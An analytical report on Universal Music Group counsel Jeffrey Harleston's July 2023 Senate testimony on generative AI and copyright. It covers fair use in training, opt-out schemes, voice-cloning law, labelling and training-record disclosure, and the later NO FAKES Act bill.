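# Jeffrey Harleston's July 2023 Senate testimony on AI for Universal Music Group

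## What was the July 2023 hearing, and what did the other witnesses say?

On 12 July 2023 Jeffrey Harleston, general counsel of Universal Music Group (UMG), testified to a US Senate subcommittee about generative AI and copyright. Generative AI is software that learns patterns from large collections of existing works to produce new text, images, audio or video. Harleston asked Congress for a federal right for people to control the use of their voice and likeness, a way to inspect AI developers' records of their training data, and labels on AI-generated content. The other four witnesses were the policy head of an AI company, the general counsel of a software company, a law professor and a concept artist.

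The Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Intellectual Property held the hearing. Christopher Coons, a Democrat from Delaware, was the chair, and Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, was the ranking member, the subcommittee's senior member from the minority party. They had held their first hearing on AI on 7 June, on the subject of patents, according to the law firm Manatt's *Five Takeaways From the U.S. Senate Subcommittee on Intellectual Property*.

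Coons began the second hearing with "AI, AI", a song set to the tune of "New York, New York". ChatGPT wrote the lyrics, and another AI tool imitated Frank Sinatra's voice and phrasing. The rights holders had agreed to it. According to the transcript in the hearing's printed record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024), Coons asked whether, if they had not agreed, ChatGPT would have infringed the original song's copyright by imitating its lyrics, whether the imitation of the voice would have violated Sinatra's rights, and whether anyone could own a copyright in the result.

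Sinatra was a UMG artist, as Harleston pointed out. UMG owns record labels including Motown, Def Jam, Island, Blue Note and Capitol, as well as a music publisher, a merchandising company and a film and video division. In *Written Testimony of Jeff Harleston*, Harleston (2023) described his thirty years with the company, including time running Def Jam and in management at Geffen Records. Earlier that year, an AI-generated track called "Heart on My Sleeve" had gone viral by imitating the voices of Drake and The Weeknd, both UMG artists. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, praised UMG for getting Spotify and Apple Music to take it down, and said the episode had shown many people that the country had no federal law on the subject.

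### The law behind the questions

Copyright law treats a piece of recorded music as two works. The composition is the melody and lyrics, which songwriters and their publishers usually control. The sound recording captures a specific performance and usually belongs to a label or an artist. A streaming service needs rights to both, and UMG has both publishing and recording businesses. Neither copyright covers the sound of a singer's voice itself, so a new track can imitate a singer without reproducing any existing song or recording.

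To protect their voice, a singer has to rely on the right of publicity, a person's right to control the use of their name, image, likeness or voice. In the United States, that right has rested on state law. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, said that roughly half the states had such laws and that a person harmed by a fake recording in the other half had little recourse. Coons's parody involved all three kinds of right because it used a famous composition, the voice tool drew on Sinatra's recordings, and the result sounded like him.

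Copyright also has a large exception, fair use, which allows some uses of copyrighted works without permission. Courts judge it case by case on four factors in the Copyright Act: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was used, and the effect on the market for it. Since 1994 the central question under the first factor has been whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new, with a further purpose or a different character. In the spring of 2023 the Supreme Court applied that test in *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith* and sided with a photographer against the foundation, which had licensed a Warhol portrait based on her picture. Blackburn welcomed the decision and said fair use had become "a fairly useful way to steal" in the music industry.

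### Is training fair use?

In training, a model learns from a collection of works, which developers copy in order to process them. Stability AI had trained its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on about two billion pairs of images and captions. The pairs came from LAION-5B, a public list of some five billion image links and captions that a European nonprofit had compiled from the web. In *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), Ben Brooks, the company's head of public policy, defended this training as fair use. He said the model learns which shapes, textures and patterns go with which words, and keeps none of the pictures. He gave the example of a generated hand with nine fingers, a mistake that a program pasting together photographs of hands would not have made.

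The hand is decent evidence of how such models usually work, but it does not show that they never reproduce a picture. Brooks listed "overfitting", in which a model relies too heavily on elements of particular training images, among the problems the company was trying to fix.

Matthew Sag, a professor at Emory University School of Law, gave the fuller legal argument in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Sag, 2023). He began with the rule that copyright protects original expression but not facts, ideas or abstractions. Courts have several times allowed people to copy whole works as an intermediate step, provided the end product passes little or none of the original expression to a new audience, and Sag calls these uses "non-expressive". In 1992 an appeals court allowed a company to copy Sega's game software to work out how to make compatible games. Later courts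 allowed the copying of student essays to detect plagiarism and of library books to build a searchable index. Sag argued that a language model learns from its training data as a student does, rather than copying it like "a scribe in a monastery". The copying that needs a legal justification happens earlier, when the developer assembles and prepares the training data, and he argued that this is usually fair use because the model's output does not resemble the works in that data.

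That last step is a factual claim, as Sag acknowledged. Models sometimes memorise their training data, especially when it contains many duplicates. Image models are prone to what he called the Snoopy problem, in which a character appears so often in the data that the model learns to draw it. If ordinary and foreseeable uses of a model produce infringing material, the non-expressive argument fails, and Sag saw no obvious fair use argument to replace it outside non-commercial research. He added that a court might also hold it against a commercial developer if it had taken books from pirate libraries or ignored websites' signals against automated collection.

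Sag thought that models very rarely copy their training data. Karla Ortiz, a concept artist who helped create the look of Marvel's *Doctor Strange*, cited a study by researchers at the University of Maryland and New York University in *Written Testimony of Karla Ortiz* (2023). The study estimated that 1.88 percent of a model's outputs closely reproduced images in the LAION data, but it searched only a small fraction of that data, so the true rate could be higher. Even if copying at that rate is rare for any one user, it adds up to a great many pictures across millions of users, and Sag's test gives no threshold. Ortiz also quoted Stability's September 2022 announcement of a music generator, in which the company warned that a model trained on copyrighted data might cause legal trouble because models of that type tend to memorise, a caution it had not shown with pictures.

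Ortiz was suing Stability AI and the image companies Midjourney and DeviantArt over the use of her art. She told the senators that developers had taken almost all her work, and that of hundreds of thousands of other artists, to build products that then competed with the artists for jobs. Users had typed the name of one Polish illustrator, Greg Rutkowski, into image generators about 400,000 times by December 2022. She asked Congress to require consent, credit, compensation and transparency. In her oral statement she called training on artists' work illegal, although her written statement acknowledged that no court had yet decided whether it was fair use.

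Her complaint about competition is a harder problem for Sag's theory than the complaint about copying. Blackburn asked him whether unlicensed training could be fair use if the output replaces human work. Sag replied that "commercial replacement should not be the test". In his view, the test is whether the output takes too much of an artist's original expression, and a rival product that takes none is lawful competition. An illustrator who loses commissions to a machine that never copies a drawing would therefore have no copyright claim. He was a little less firm in his written statement, where he allowed that a use that substantially undermined the incentives behind copyright could arguably be unfair. Courts did not begin to rule on AI training until later.

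Dana Rao, general counsel of Adobe, the maker of Photoshop, said in *Written Testimony of Dana Rao* (2023) that training would typically be transformative, because a software program is very different from an image, but that the law remained unsettled where outputs closely resembled a work in the training data. Adobe had therefore trained its image generator, Firefly, on material it considered "commercially safe". Rao's accounts of that material varied. His written statement named only licensed pictures from Adobe Stock, the company's photo library. His opening remarks added openly licensed images and works whose copyright had expired. When Coons asked, he said that the version then on the web used Adobe Stock alone. In September, an Adobe interview with the software trade group BSA (2023) added "moderated generative AI content".

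The difference matters because Tillis and others presented Adobe as the company that asked permission first. Ortiz disputed this. Citing press reports, she said that photographers who sold through Adobe Stock had never been given the chance to agree to AI training and could not withdraw. She also suspected that Adobe had trained Firefly on AI-generated pictures, which could bring in other artists' work indirectly. The September interview supports her suspicion about AI-generated content, but not her further suggestion that her own work was in it. Still, Firefly was on the market, and Rao told Klobuchar that a company could build a sophisticated model without using copyrighted material against its owners' wishes. In his written answers, *Questions from Senator Tillis for Dana Rao*, Rao (2023) said that the narrower dataset had required extra engineering and testing to make the results accurate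 and less biased.

### Opting in or opting out

Stability and Adobe both offered artists a way to opt out, which means a developer may train on a work until its owner objects. Harleston and Ortiz wanted an opt-in system, in which the developer must first get the owner's agreement. The senators spent much of the hearing on the difference.

Coons asked Brooks whether copyright owners knew that Stability had used their works, and whether the company paid them. Brooks said that LAION's list was public, so artists could search it by name or image address on a website and ask to opt out. When it came to payment, he talked about the scale and diversity of the data. Senator Mazie Hirono, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked again, and Brooks said that for the initial training on billions of images "there is no arrangement in place". After the hearing, Tillis asked in written questions for the record whether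 Stability had sought licences. Brooks (2023), in *Response to questions from Senator Tillis for Mr. Ben Brooks*, repeated the fair use argument, said the company was exploring ways to reward creators, and named no licence.

Brooks told the senators that Stability had received opt-out requests covering more than 160 million images and would honour them in its next models. That is about 3 percent of LAION's five billion links. His prepared statement gives the figure as 160 million requests, not images, which is different because one owner can withdraw many images at once. Brooks did not say how many of the withdrawn images were among the two billion that Stability had already used.

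Senator Alex Padilla, a Democrat from California, asked how a model unlearns a picture. Brooks explained that Stability removes the image from the dataset and trains a new model on what is left. But some releases are adjusted versions of an earlier model, and those may keep what the earlier model learned. Padilla thought the process would become unworkable as removal requests piled up.

Ortiz had made the same point a few minutes earlier, saying that what a trained model has learned cannot be removed because the methods for doing so did not yet work at the necessary scale. Brooks's answer largely confirmed this. An opt-out keeps a work out of the next fully retrained model but does not change the current one. Stability also publishes its models for anyone to download, so copies of old models stay in circulation.

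Better technology would not resolve her other objections. An artist may not know that the dataset exists, may not read English, or may not know how to write the file that tells web crawlers to stay away. Other people upload artists' pictures without asking. New models appear constantly, and artists would have to check each one. Ortiz thought opting out put the work on the wrong party, and proposed that developers start with works in the public domain and license everything else. Harleston added that it is hard to opt out "if you don't know what has been opted in".

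Rao proposed a "Do Not Train" tag that creators could attach to a file and that would stay with it across the internet. He suggested that Congress could require platforms to keep such tags in place. This would address Ortiz's complaint about having to pursue each developer separately, but artists would still have to act first, and the tag would come too late for pictures already in a dataset. Brooks and Sag both pointed to the European Union, where commercial developers may mine works unless the owner has reserved the rights in machine-readable form. Research institutions there do not have to honour the reservation.

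All of these schemes depend on knowing what a developer used, but in their written answers the witnesses disagreed about how much developers should have to disclose. In *Answers to Questions*, Sag (2023) proposed that developers relying on fair use should have to keep records of every copyrighted work they copied and where it came from, although he had argued hardest for fair use in legal terms. They would also have to publish a summary, let individuals check whether their own works were included, and open the data to a government audit. Rao preferred to limit disclosure to the names of datasets or the types of data in them. Brooks thought existing law was sufficient and said that developers might choose to keep some datasets closed. Nobody on the panel opposed labels on AI-generated work, but Rao and Sag warned that it would be hard to draw the line once people routinely mixed AI with their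 own work.

### Voice, likeness and style

In *Federal Right of Publicity Takes Center Stage in Senate Hearing on AI*, the law professor Rothman (2023) was surprised by how much of the afternoon hearing on copyright concerned the right of publicity. All five witnesses saw some case for stronger rules against the misuse of a person's likeness, but they had quite different rules in mind.

Rao proposed a federal anti-impersonation right (FAIR) against people who intentionally and commercially use AI to impersonate an artist's likeness or style. Including style was ambitious because copyright does not protect it. Brooks supported clear rules on the improper use of likeness, especially voices, but wanted to leave "free experimentation with style" alone. Sag was alarmed that the discussion had focused so much on celebrities. He wanted a national right that would protect anyone from a deepfake,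 including "just an anonymous law professor".

They also differed on remedies. Rao and Ortiz favoured statutory damages, sums fixed by law that a victim can claim without proving a financial loss. An illustrator with no legal department might find a lawsuit worth bringing only if such damages were available. Sag opposed statutory damages as "a honeypot for opportunistic lawyers" and preferred court orders and compensation for actual harm. He noted that a court order might force a developer to retrain its model. Rao would generally have held the person who misused the tool responsible and left the toolmaker's liability to its contracts with users.

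Several organisations then filed statements for the record. The Motion Picture Association's *MPA Statement to the Senate Judiciary Committee IP Subcommittee* (2023) dealt with the possible federal right over digital replicas, which are realistic computer-generated imitations of a person's voice or appearance. SAG-AFTRA, the union of screen actors and recording artists, also submitted a statement, as did the Digital Media Association, or DiMA (2023), on behalf of audio streaming companies including Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon and YouTube. Blackburn had raised the streaming companies' role in policing AI tracks with Harleston. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, wanted Congress to leave copyright law as it was. CCIA (2023) argued that training was already fair use, and that when an AI system produced an infringing work, the person who requested and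 published it should generally be liable.

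## What did Harleston ask Congress to do, and how well do his arguments hold?

Harleston asked Congress for new legislation to create a federal right of publicity and to require inspectable training records and labels. He did not ask for a new law requiring consent for training, because he thought copyright law already did. In his prepared testimony, he called that law "largely fit for purpose" and unlicensed training "blatant infringement", and found it "a bit astonishing" that anyone had to litigate the point. When Hirono asked whether a company must get every artist's consent before training on their work, he said yes.

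Harleston wanted Congress to make clear that existing law applied to AI developers. Senator Tillis sent him eighteen written questions after the hearing, and in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Jeffrey Harleston*, Harleston predicted extensive litigation if Congress did not do this. He also added a fourth request, to "future-proof" copyright law, but did not say what he would change.

### A federal right over the voice

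Blackburn gave Harleston thirty seconds to explain why state publicity laws were not enough. He said they were inconsistent. He wanted a federal right that would override them (preemption) and count as intellectual property.

That status matters because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from most liability for what their users post. The protection does not cover intellectual property claims, but courts have not settled whether those include state publicity claims. Rothman pointed out that a federal intellectual property right would resolve this. Harleston told Klobuchar that it would also help platforms by giving them "a hook beyond copyright" for taking down deepfakes. He acknowledged that streaming services were in a difficult position and welcomed Blackburn's suggestion that their responsibility should depend on what they knew.

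Rothman was more cautious about preemption. New York's legislators had once considered replacing the state's old privacy statute with a new right of publicity, and saw that this risked unsettling more than a century of precedent. A federal law with clear exemptions might also do more for the companies that singers sue than for the singers. She also worried about whether people could sign the right away. If a singer could transfer it to a record company, the company would control the singer's voice. Harleston represented a record company and did not say whether he wanted the right to be transferable.

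### What copyright covers in a voice clone

Harleston argued that people who clone a singer's voice usually break copyright law before anyone hears the result. His example was a cover, in which someone makes a famous singer appear to perform another song. They first separate the vocal from the instruments in an existing recording, which copies part of that recording. They then copy the vocal again to train a voice model, and that copy reproduces both the recording and the song sung on it.

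They may have committed two further violations, depending on how they obtained and handled the recording. They may have stream-ripped it, which means saving a permanent file from a service that only streams. Section 1201 of the Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical controls on access to a work. They may also have removed the embedded information that identifies the work and its owner, which section 1202 restricts.

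Music companies have since brought both claims against AI developers. In April 2026 a judge allowed Sony Music to pursue a stream-ripping claim against the music generator Udio, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). Udio had argued that YouTube's system controls copying and not access, which matters because section 1201 does not prohibit the act of getting around a copy control. Music publishers were less successful with section 1202 in their case against Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude. The court dismissed that claim in March 2025 because their allegations were insufficient, according to TorrentFreak's *Anthropic Scores Preliminary Victory in AI-Copyright Clash Against Music Companies (Updated)*. The publishers then filed an amended version.

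The two copying claims face a fair use defence. Harleston wrote that in such cases "copyright law has clearly been violated", but he never mentioned fair use at the hearing or in writing. The AI developer on the same panel relied mainly on that defence, and if it succeeds, the copying for training that Harleston described is lawful.

His argument is even weaker for the finished track. The owner of a sound recording can stop others from reusing its sounds. But under section 114(b), reproduced in OpenJurist's *17 USC 114*, that right does not cover a recording made entirely of other sounds, "even though such sounds imitate or simulate" the original. The rule dates from the 1971 Sound Recording Act. According to a legislative note on the section, available from CustomsMobile, it applies even when a performer sets out to copy another "as exactly as possible".

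Harleston wrote that cloned covers infringe both the song and the original track. He was right about the song if nobody had licensed it, and about the track if the person making the cover had kept the original backing music. But a completely new recording in the singer's voice does not infringe the original track, however similar the two sound.

In July 2025 a federal court in New York applied this rule to AI. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, had supplied recordings through the freelance site Fiverr to people who turned out to be working for Lovo, a text-to-speech company. They alleged Lovo then cloned their voices. The judge dismissed their copyright claim over the clones because copyright law protects the original recordings, not the qualities of a voice, as Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025) explains. He allowed their claim under New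 York's publicity law to continue.

The actors had also sued under federal trademark law, which prohibits misleading people about who endorses a product. The Southern District of New York (2025) saw no reason to exclude voices from that protection altogether, but it dismissed the trademark claims. The National Law Review warned that if other courts followed the decision, people in the actors' position could rely only on state law.

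This is good evidence of the gap Harleston wanted Congress to fill. A streaming service that receives a soundalike track usually can't tell how the model behind it was trained. Even if the training was illegal, the service can judge only the finished sound, and copyright may give the singer no claim over that.

Tillis asked how an AI clone differed from a person doing an impression. Harleston answered that a model can produce "an infinite number of recordings" that compete with the artist, and he said every stream of those recordings was stolen money. Scale is a sensible reason to create a new right, but it does not make imitation an infringement of the existing one. Some of those listeners would never have played the real artist, so not every stream represents lost income.

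### Who could sue, and over what harm

Coons asked what remedy a federal right should offer, and whether it should depend on commercial replacement. Sag favoured court orders and compensation for actual losses, while Rao's proposed right would apply only to deliberate, commercial impersonation. Harleston asked for a private right of action, which would let the injured person sue without waiting for a government agency. He did not want to limit it to commercial harm. People had used some artists' voices to sing words the artists would never have said, and he thought having to explain this away could irreparably damage a career.

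A singer in that position might have no claim under Rao's written proposal if the person responsible did it as a joke and made no money. Harleston's version would cover this case, but it could also cover parody and political satire, and he proposed no exceptions for either. Rothman thought the free speech problems would depend on such exceptions.

Rothman also disagreed with Sag about statutory damages. She thought they were usually the best chance, and sometimes the only chance, for ordinary people to recover money and get a lawyer. California had adopted them for people who would struggle to prove damages because their identities had no commercial value. That description fits the "anonymous law professor" whom Sag wanted to protect. Harleston took no position on statutory damages.

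### What a label would tell listeners

Harleston's request for labels was short, and its wording changed. In his prepared testimony, he asked for a label on "fully AI-generated content". At the hearing he left out "fully", and in his written answers he asked for labels on works "substantially generated by AI".

These differences affect which songs would be labeled. A label for fully generated content would not apply to a song that a person wrote and produced but released with a cloned vocal, although cloned vocals were Harleston's main concern. A label for substantially generated content might cover that song, but it might also cover uses of AI that he approved of, including a single that one artist released in several languages using a model trained on his own voice.

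Rao and Sag both saw this problem. Rao expected that most images edited in Photoshop would soon contain some human work and some AI work. Adobe's Content Credentials, a system that attaches a history of edits to a file, could record which work was human and which was AI, but Rao was not sure people would care. Sag mentioned writers who use a chatbot to smooth their prose.

In his written answers, Sag suggested that the purpose of a label should determine what needs one. If people want to know whether to treat something as a creative work, the threshold for calling it AI-generated could be quite high. If they need protection from deception, any manipulation should be disclosed, because a news photograph of the Pope in a white puffer jacket is fake whatever tool was used. Harleston gave both reasons for labelling, as he thought consumers should know whether a human had made a song and whether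 the voice was really their favourite artist's. Those aims probably need different rules.

Harleston did not expect labels on AI-generated content to achieve much alone. He wrote that "mere disclosure does not solve the underlying problem" if someone has used a voice without permission. Klobuchar had made a similar point about political deepfakes, where viewers may believe what they see before they reach the notice at the end. Harleston concluded that the best way to reduce the risks was to regulate how developers train their models.

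### Training records and the "Catch-22"

Harleston wanted developers to record where their training material came from and what permission they had to use it, and to let copyright owners inspect those records without going to court. Otherwise, he wrote, owners faced a "Catch-22" because they could not sue without proof that a developer had used their work, but could get that proof only in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when the parties exchange documents.

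The second part misstates the law. The owner of an American work normally has to register it before suing, but does not have to prove infringement until later in the case. Since the Supreme Court's 2007 decision in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly*, a complaint has had to state enough facts to make the claim plausible. Owners can often meet this standard with indirect evidence, such as a chatbot reciting their lyrics.

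The publishers in the Anthropic case alleged that training Claude on their lyrics had allowed its users to obtain the lyrics, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025). Anthropic did not ask the court to dismiss the publishers' main claim, which was for direct infringement. Harleston told the senators in his prepared 2023 testimony that UMG knew of similar training on its own work: "We know some generative AI engines have been trained on our copyrighted library".

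Plaintiffs must still plead a plausible claim, as the actors suing Lovo found. The judge dismissed their claim about training because they had not explained how Lovo used their recordings "even at a very high level of generality", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025). He let them try again, and their brief that October, *Lehrman et al v. Lovo Inc* (2025), had a section on how Lovo had trained its system with their work.

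It is hard for outsiders to describe what happened inside a company, especially when the model's output does not resemble any particular work. It is harder for an illustrator or a session musician than for UMG, which has lawyers and can afford to investigate. Harleston's prepared testimony made this more modest argument, calling litigation "truly an insurmountable roadblock for individual creators". "Insurmountable" is too strong, since individual artists were already suing, but the cost and the missing information are good reasons for an inspection right, even without the Catch-22 argument.

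Tillis also asked when a company should be excused from publishing its records. Harleston replied that it never should be, and that trade secret arguments "do not hold water" given the potential for bias, misinformation and harm to copyright owners.

Developers have a reasonable case against disclosing their training data. Brooks said companies often adapt a general model with proprietary data, which they may be unable or unwilling to share. A bank might use confidential customer records, for example. He also said that a dataset's content and structure affect how well the model works, so a competitor could learn something valuable from seeing them. Sag agreed that a dataset's composition could be a trade secret, and said that publishing it could expose personal information.

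Harleston's reply addressed none of this. The harm to copyright owners explains why they need to know whether a developer used their work, but not why the public should see a bank's customer records. He had originally asked only for a way for owners to inspect developers' records. Sag's proposed lookup tool and government audit would meet most of that need while keeping the full dataset private.

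Sag was in some ways stricter than Harleston about the records. He wanted them to include works a developer had copied but discarded before training. He also thought a title and web address might not identify a work well enough, so a developer might have to archive a permanent copy. He expected the burden to be small because careful developers should be keeping track of their data anyway.

### Can consent work for billions of works?

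Hirono raised the practical objection that AI companies train on billions of items and could not negotiate with everyone. Harleston replied that licensed music platforms already take in "millions and millions of songs every week". The industry had learned to do this even though every track involves separate rights in the song and the recording.

In his written answers, Harleston describes how licensing could work. Recordings, compositions and contributors have standard identification numbers, and a nonprofit consortium called DDEX maintains a common format for sharing information about them. Labels could send the same information with music they license for AI training. Sampling also has an established market. An artist who wants to use part of an old recording in a new one generally asks the owners of both the recording and the song for permission, and either can refuse.

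A company building a music generator could probably license its training data, because a few large companies control much of the commercially released music and know what they own.

It is much weaker evidence about the rest of the internet. Brooks told Coons that language models learn from "snippets of text from all over the internet" as well as from books. The image dataset behind Stable Diffusion lists web addresses and captions, which don't reliably identify the copyright owner. Many of those owners have never licensed anything and have no organisation to do it for them.

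Payment is another difficulty. A streaming service can count how often people play a song and pay accordingly, but Sag saw no easy way to measure how much one work contributes to a model. If every work earned an equal share, the payment would approach zero as the dataset grew. If a developer set aside $20 million for the two billion images used to train Stable Diffusion, each image would earn one cent, and finding its owner would cost far more.

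Licensing could still work. Sag expected a healthy voluntary market if developers respected opt-outs and paywalls and avoided pirate sites, and he noted that AI companies were already negotiating with media companies and stock photography agencies. Adobe had built its image generator on licensed material. But a rule requiring everyone's consent would push developers towards large catalogues and away from the open web. Ortiz would have been content with that, while Brooks doubted that the technology would have been possible without fair use.

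Even a perfectly workable licensing system would not prove that the law requires licences. Sag called that inference circular, because anyone who relies on fair use could in theory have paid instead. In the case over a searchable library of scanned books, the court counted lost licence fees only where the new use substituted for the original. Streaming services and artists who sample need permission because they deliver recorded music to listeners. Harleston treated it as settled that developers also need permission to train a model that may never reproduce the music.

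He also gave an example of AI used with consent. Lee Hyun, a South Korean singer whose music UMG distributes, had a generative AI system trained on recordings of his vocals so that he could release a single in several languages on the same day. Harleston counted six languages in his prepared testimony and seven in his written answers. This is an attractive use of the technology and an easy case for consent, because a willing singer supplied his own voice. Harleston added in his written answers that the system was also trained on the intonation of native speakers of six languages, but he did not say whether they had agreed.

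The Beatles were a better example because they had refused to put their music on streaming services until seven or eight years before the hearing. Harleston mentioned them when he interrupted his answer to Klobuchar about publicity rights to say that licensing was "not always about the commerciality" and that some artists did not want their work distributed in certain ways. Ortiz had also said that she would not want to license her art to an AI company.

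A system that only guaranteed payment would not satisfy artists like these. Under a compulsory licence, a developer could use their work for a set fee without their consent, and an opt-out would help only those who found out in time. This is Harleston's best argument for requiring developers to ask permission first. But the Beatles could keep their records off streaming services because a service clearly needs permission to play them to the public. Fair use determines whether they could also refuse a developer that only trains on those records and never plays them to the public.

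## What happened to the proposed federal right over voice and likeness?

The proposed right over voice and likeness became a bill with support from both parties, but Congress has not passed it. Senators Coons, Blackburn, Klobuchar and Tillis, who had all taken part in the July 2023 hearing, published a discussion draft of the Nurture Originals, Foster Art, and Keep Entertainment Safe (NO FAKES) Act that October.

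On 30 April 2024 Coons's subcommittee held a hearing on the draft, and Coons traced the questions behind it to July 2023. The Motion Picture Association, SAG-AFTRA and the Digital Media Association, which had filed written statements in 2023, sent witnesses. The music witnesses were the singer FKA twigs and Robert Kyncl, the chief executive of Warner Music Group, and UMG had no witness.

The four senators introduced the first formal bill, listed by Piracy Monitor as S. 4875, in July 2024. It did not pass before that Congress ended, and they reintroduced it in April 2025, according to Senator Amy Klobuchar's office. A Senate hearing on deepfakes the following month dealt largely with the new bill, S. 1367, according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025). The current version, S. 4591, dates from 20 May 2026. It is the fourth in about three years, counting the discussion draft, according to Manatt's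 *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act*.

Tennessee moved faster than Congress, and its governor signed the ELVIS Act in March 2024. The act extended the state's protection of names and likenesses to voices, made companies liable for tools whose main purpose is unauthorised imitation, and allowed record labels to sue on behalf of artists under exclusive contract. The current federal bill has versions of all three provisions.

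### How the bill works

The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the bill's text in June 2026. The new version, the *NO FAKES Act of 2026*, would give every person the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or visual likeness. A replica would have to be computer-generated, highly realistic and readily identifiable as that person. It could show a performance the person never gave, or a real one that had been fundamentally altered. Remixing and remastering wouldn't count if the copyright holder authorised them, so a label that owns the copyright in an old album could remaster it without the singer's permission.

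A living person could not sell the right or lose it in bankruptcy, but could license it for up to ten years at a time in a signed agreement that described the intended uses. A minor's licence could last up to five years, would need a court's approval, and would end when the minor turned 18. These limits would not apply to licences under a union contract that dealt with digital replicas.

The right would last ten years after a person's death. Heirs could renew it in five-year terms, up to seventy years, if they show that the voice or likeness is still in public use. The committee added that a commercially available recording counts as public use. The estate of a singer whose albums stay on streaming services could therefore renew by filing the required notice with the Copyright Office.

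Rothman had worried in 2023 that a singer might sign the right over to a record company. The bill rules out a permanent transfer, but a company could still get an exclusive licence for ten years and keep using authorised replicas after the licence ended. The bill would largely not affect contracts that singers signed before the law took effect, because it creates no liability for conduct those contracts cover. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, considers the protections for performers too weak, according to Complete Music Update (2026).

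The bill would prohibit making an unauthorised replica available to the public. It would also prohibit offering a product that is designed or marketed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of specific people, or that has little other commercial use. Cloning a voice without ever releasing the result would be legal, as would supplying a general-purpose music generator that a customer then misuses. This suits Adobe, whose general counsel had wanted to hold the person who misused a tool responsible.

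Individuals, and most companies that do not host other people's uploads, would be liable only if they knew a replica was unauthorised or deliberately avoided finding out. This rule would cover a streaming service that gets its music from distributors, and the service could also avoid liability by removing a track as soon as feasible after learning that it contained an unauthorised replica. The distributor that supplied the track could also be liable. The rule is close to the knowledge-based one that Harleston welcomed in 2023.

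Platforms for user uploads, such as YouTube, would follow a notice and takedown procedure:

1. The person whose voice or likeness it is, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a notice that identifies the replica and where to find it. They must state in good faith that none of the bill's exceptions applies.
2. The platform removes the replica as soon as is feasible. It must also remove later uploads that match the replica's "digital fingerprint", a code unique to that piece of material.
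3. The uploader can send a counter-notice explaining why the material was lawful.
4. The platform may restore the material after at least 14 days, unless the other side has sued. It does not have to.

A person who complains could sign the notice electronically, while an uploader who objects would have to sign the counter-notice on paper in front of a notary. But anyone who knowingly made a false statement in either document would owe at least $25,000, and failing to consider the exceptions in good faith would count as a knowing falsehood.

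The exceptions cover news, commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire and parody. They also cover documentaries and biographical works, even partly fictional ones, unless the replica gives the false impression that the person took part. The biographical exception is narrower for music, so a film-maker who adds a cloned singing voice to a biographical film could rely on it only where the First Amendment protects the use. None of the exceptions applies to sexually explicit replicas.

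A winning plaintiff could recover either a fixed sum or their actual losses plus the defendant's profits, whichever is greater. The fixed sum would be $5,000 per work against an individual, and $25,000 per work against a company or against a platform that has tried in good faith to follow the procedure. A platform that has not tried would owe $5,000 for each copy or showing, up to $750,000 per work. A winning plaintiff would also recover legal fees, but a winning defendant would recover them only if the plaintiff had sued in bad faith.

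### How it compares with the requests of 2023

| Issue | Positions in 2023 | S. 4591 |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property status | Harleston wanted it, partly because of Section 230 | Yes, with an explicit statement that Section 230 does not block claims |
| Private right of action | Harleston wanted one that did not depend on commercial harm; Rao's proposal required commercial impersonation | Yes, with no commercial requirement |
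| Preemption | Harleston wanted a federal right to override state laws | Only in part |
| Takedowns | Harleston wanted platforms to have a reason beyond copyright to remove deepfakes | Yes, through notice and takedown |
| People protected | Sag wanted the right to cover everyone | Every person, living or dead |
| Fixed damages | Rao and Ortiz were in favour, Sag was against, and Harleston took no position | Yes |
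| Labels | Harleston thought disclosure did not excuse using a voice without permission | A label or disclaimer is no defence |
| Artistic style | Rao wanted protection; Brooks wanted to leave style alone | No protection |

Harleston got the least of what he wanted on preemption. The bill would displace state claims over digital replicas in expressive works, but it exempts claims that already existed on 2 January 2025. Tennessee's ELVIS Act would survive, and so would New York's publicity law, which the voice actors are using against Lovo. States could also keep regulating sexually explicit and election-related replicas. Platforms would therefore have to comply with both the federal law and the older state laws, a patchwork that NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, has objected to. Exempting the older claims does avoid the loss of state precedent that Rothman had warned about.

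Sag's anonymous law professor could sue over a deliberate deepfake, even a noncommercial one, but not over a generated face that resembled theirs by chance. The committee added that limit for people who have no public recognition or whose likeness has no commercial value. It does not apply to replicas that happen to resemble celebrities.

Fixed damages would help the professor, but $5,000 might not cover a lawyer's fees, so the right to recover those fees probably matters more. That right also lends some support to Sag's warning about "opportunistic lawyers", since a lawyer could bring many small claims and expect the defendants to pay the fees for the successful ones.

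The bill would also let music companies enforce the right themselves, which is valuable to UMG but which Harleston had not asked for. A company could sue over a replica of an artist if it had an exclusive recording contract with the artist or an exclusive licence to distribute even a single recording of the artist's performance. It could also send takedown notices and ask a court clerk for a subpoena to identify an anonymous uploader. The bill does not require the company to get the artist's agreement first.

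UMG could have used the proposed right against "Heart on My Sleeve" without arguing about what copyright covers. If an artist permits a replica, the label would normally have no claim under the bill, because the replica is authorised. But if the artist has already given the label an exclusive licence over their voice, the label's permission may be required instead of the artist's.

### How much did the hearing contribute?

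The timing suggests that the hearing had some influence on the draft, which came out three months later. The draft's four sponsors had all attended the hearing, and Coons referred back to it in 2024. His remark is the most direct evidence available, but he credited the hearing, which had five witnesses, and did not single out Harleston.

The senators had several reasons besides Harleston's testimony to write a bill that autumn. Coons had raised the possibility of a federal right in his opening statement, before Harleston spoke. Rao proposed a similar right that day on behalf of Adobe, and Sag wanted national protection against deepfakes. "Heart on My Sleeve" had already drawn attention to the problem. Two days after the hearing, SAG-AFTRA's actors went on strike, and studios' use of digital replicas was one of the main disputes.

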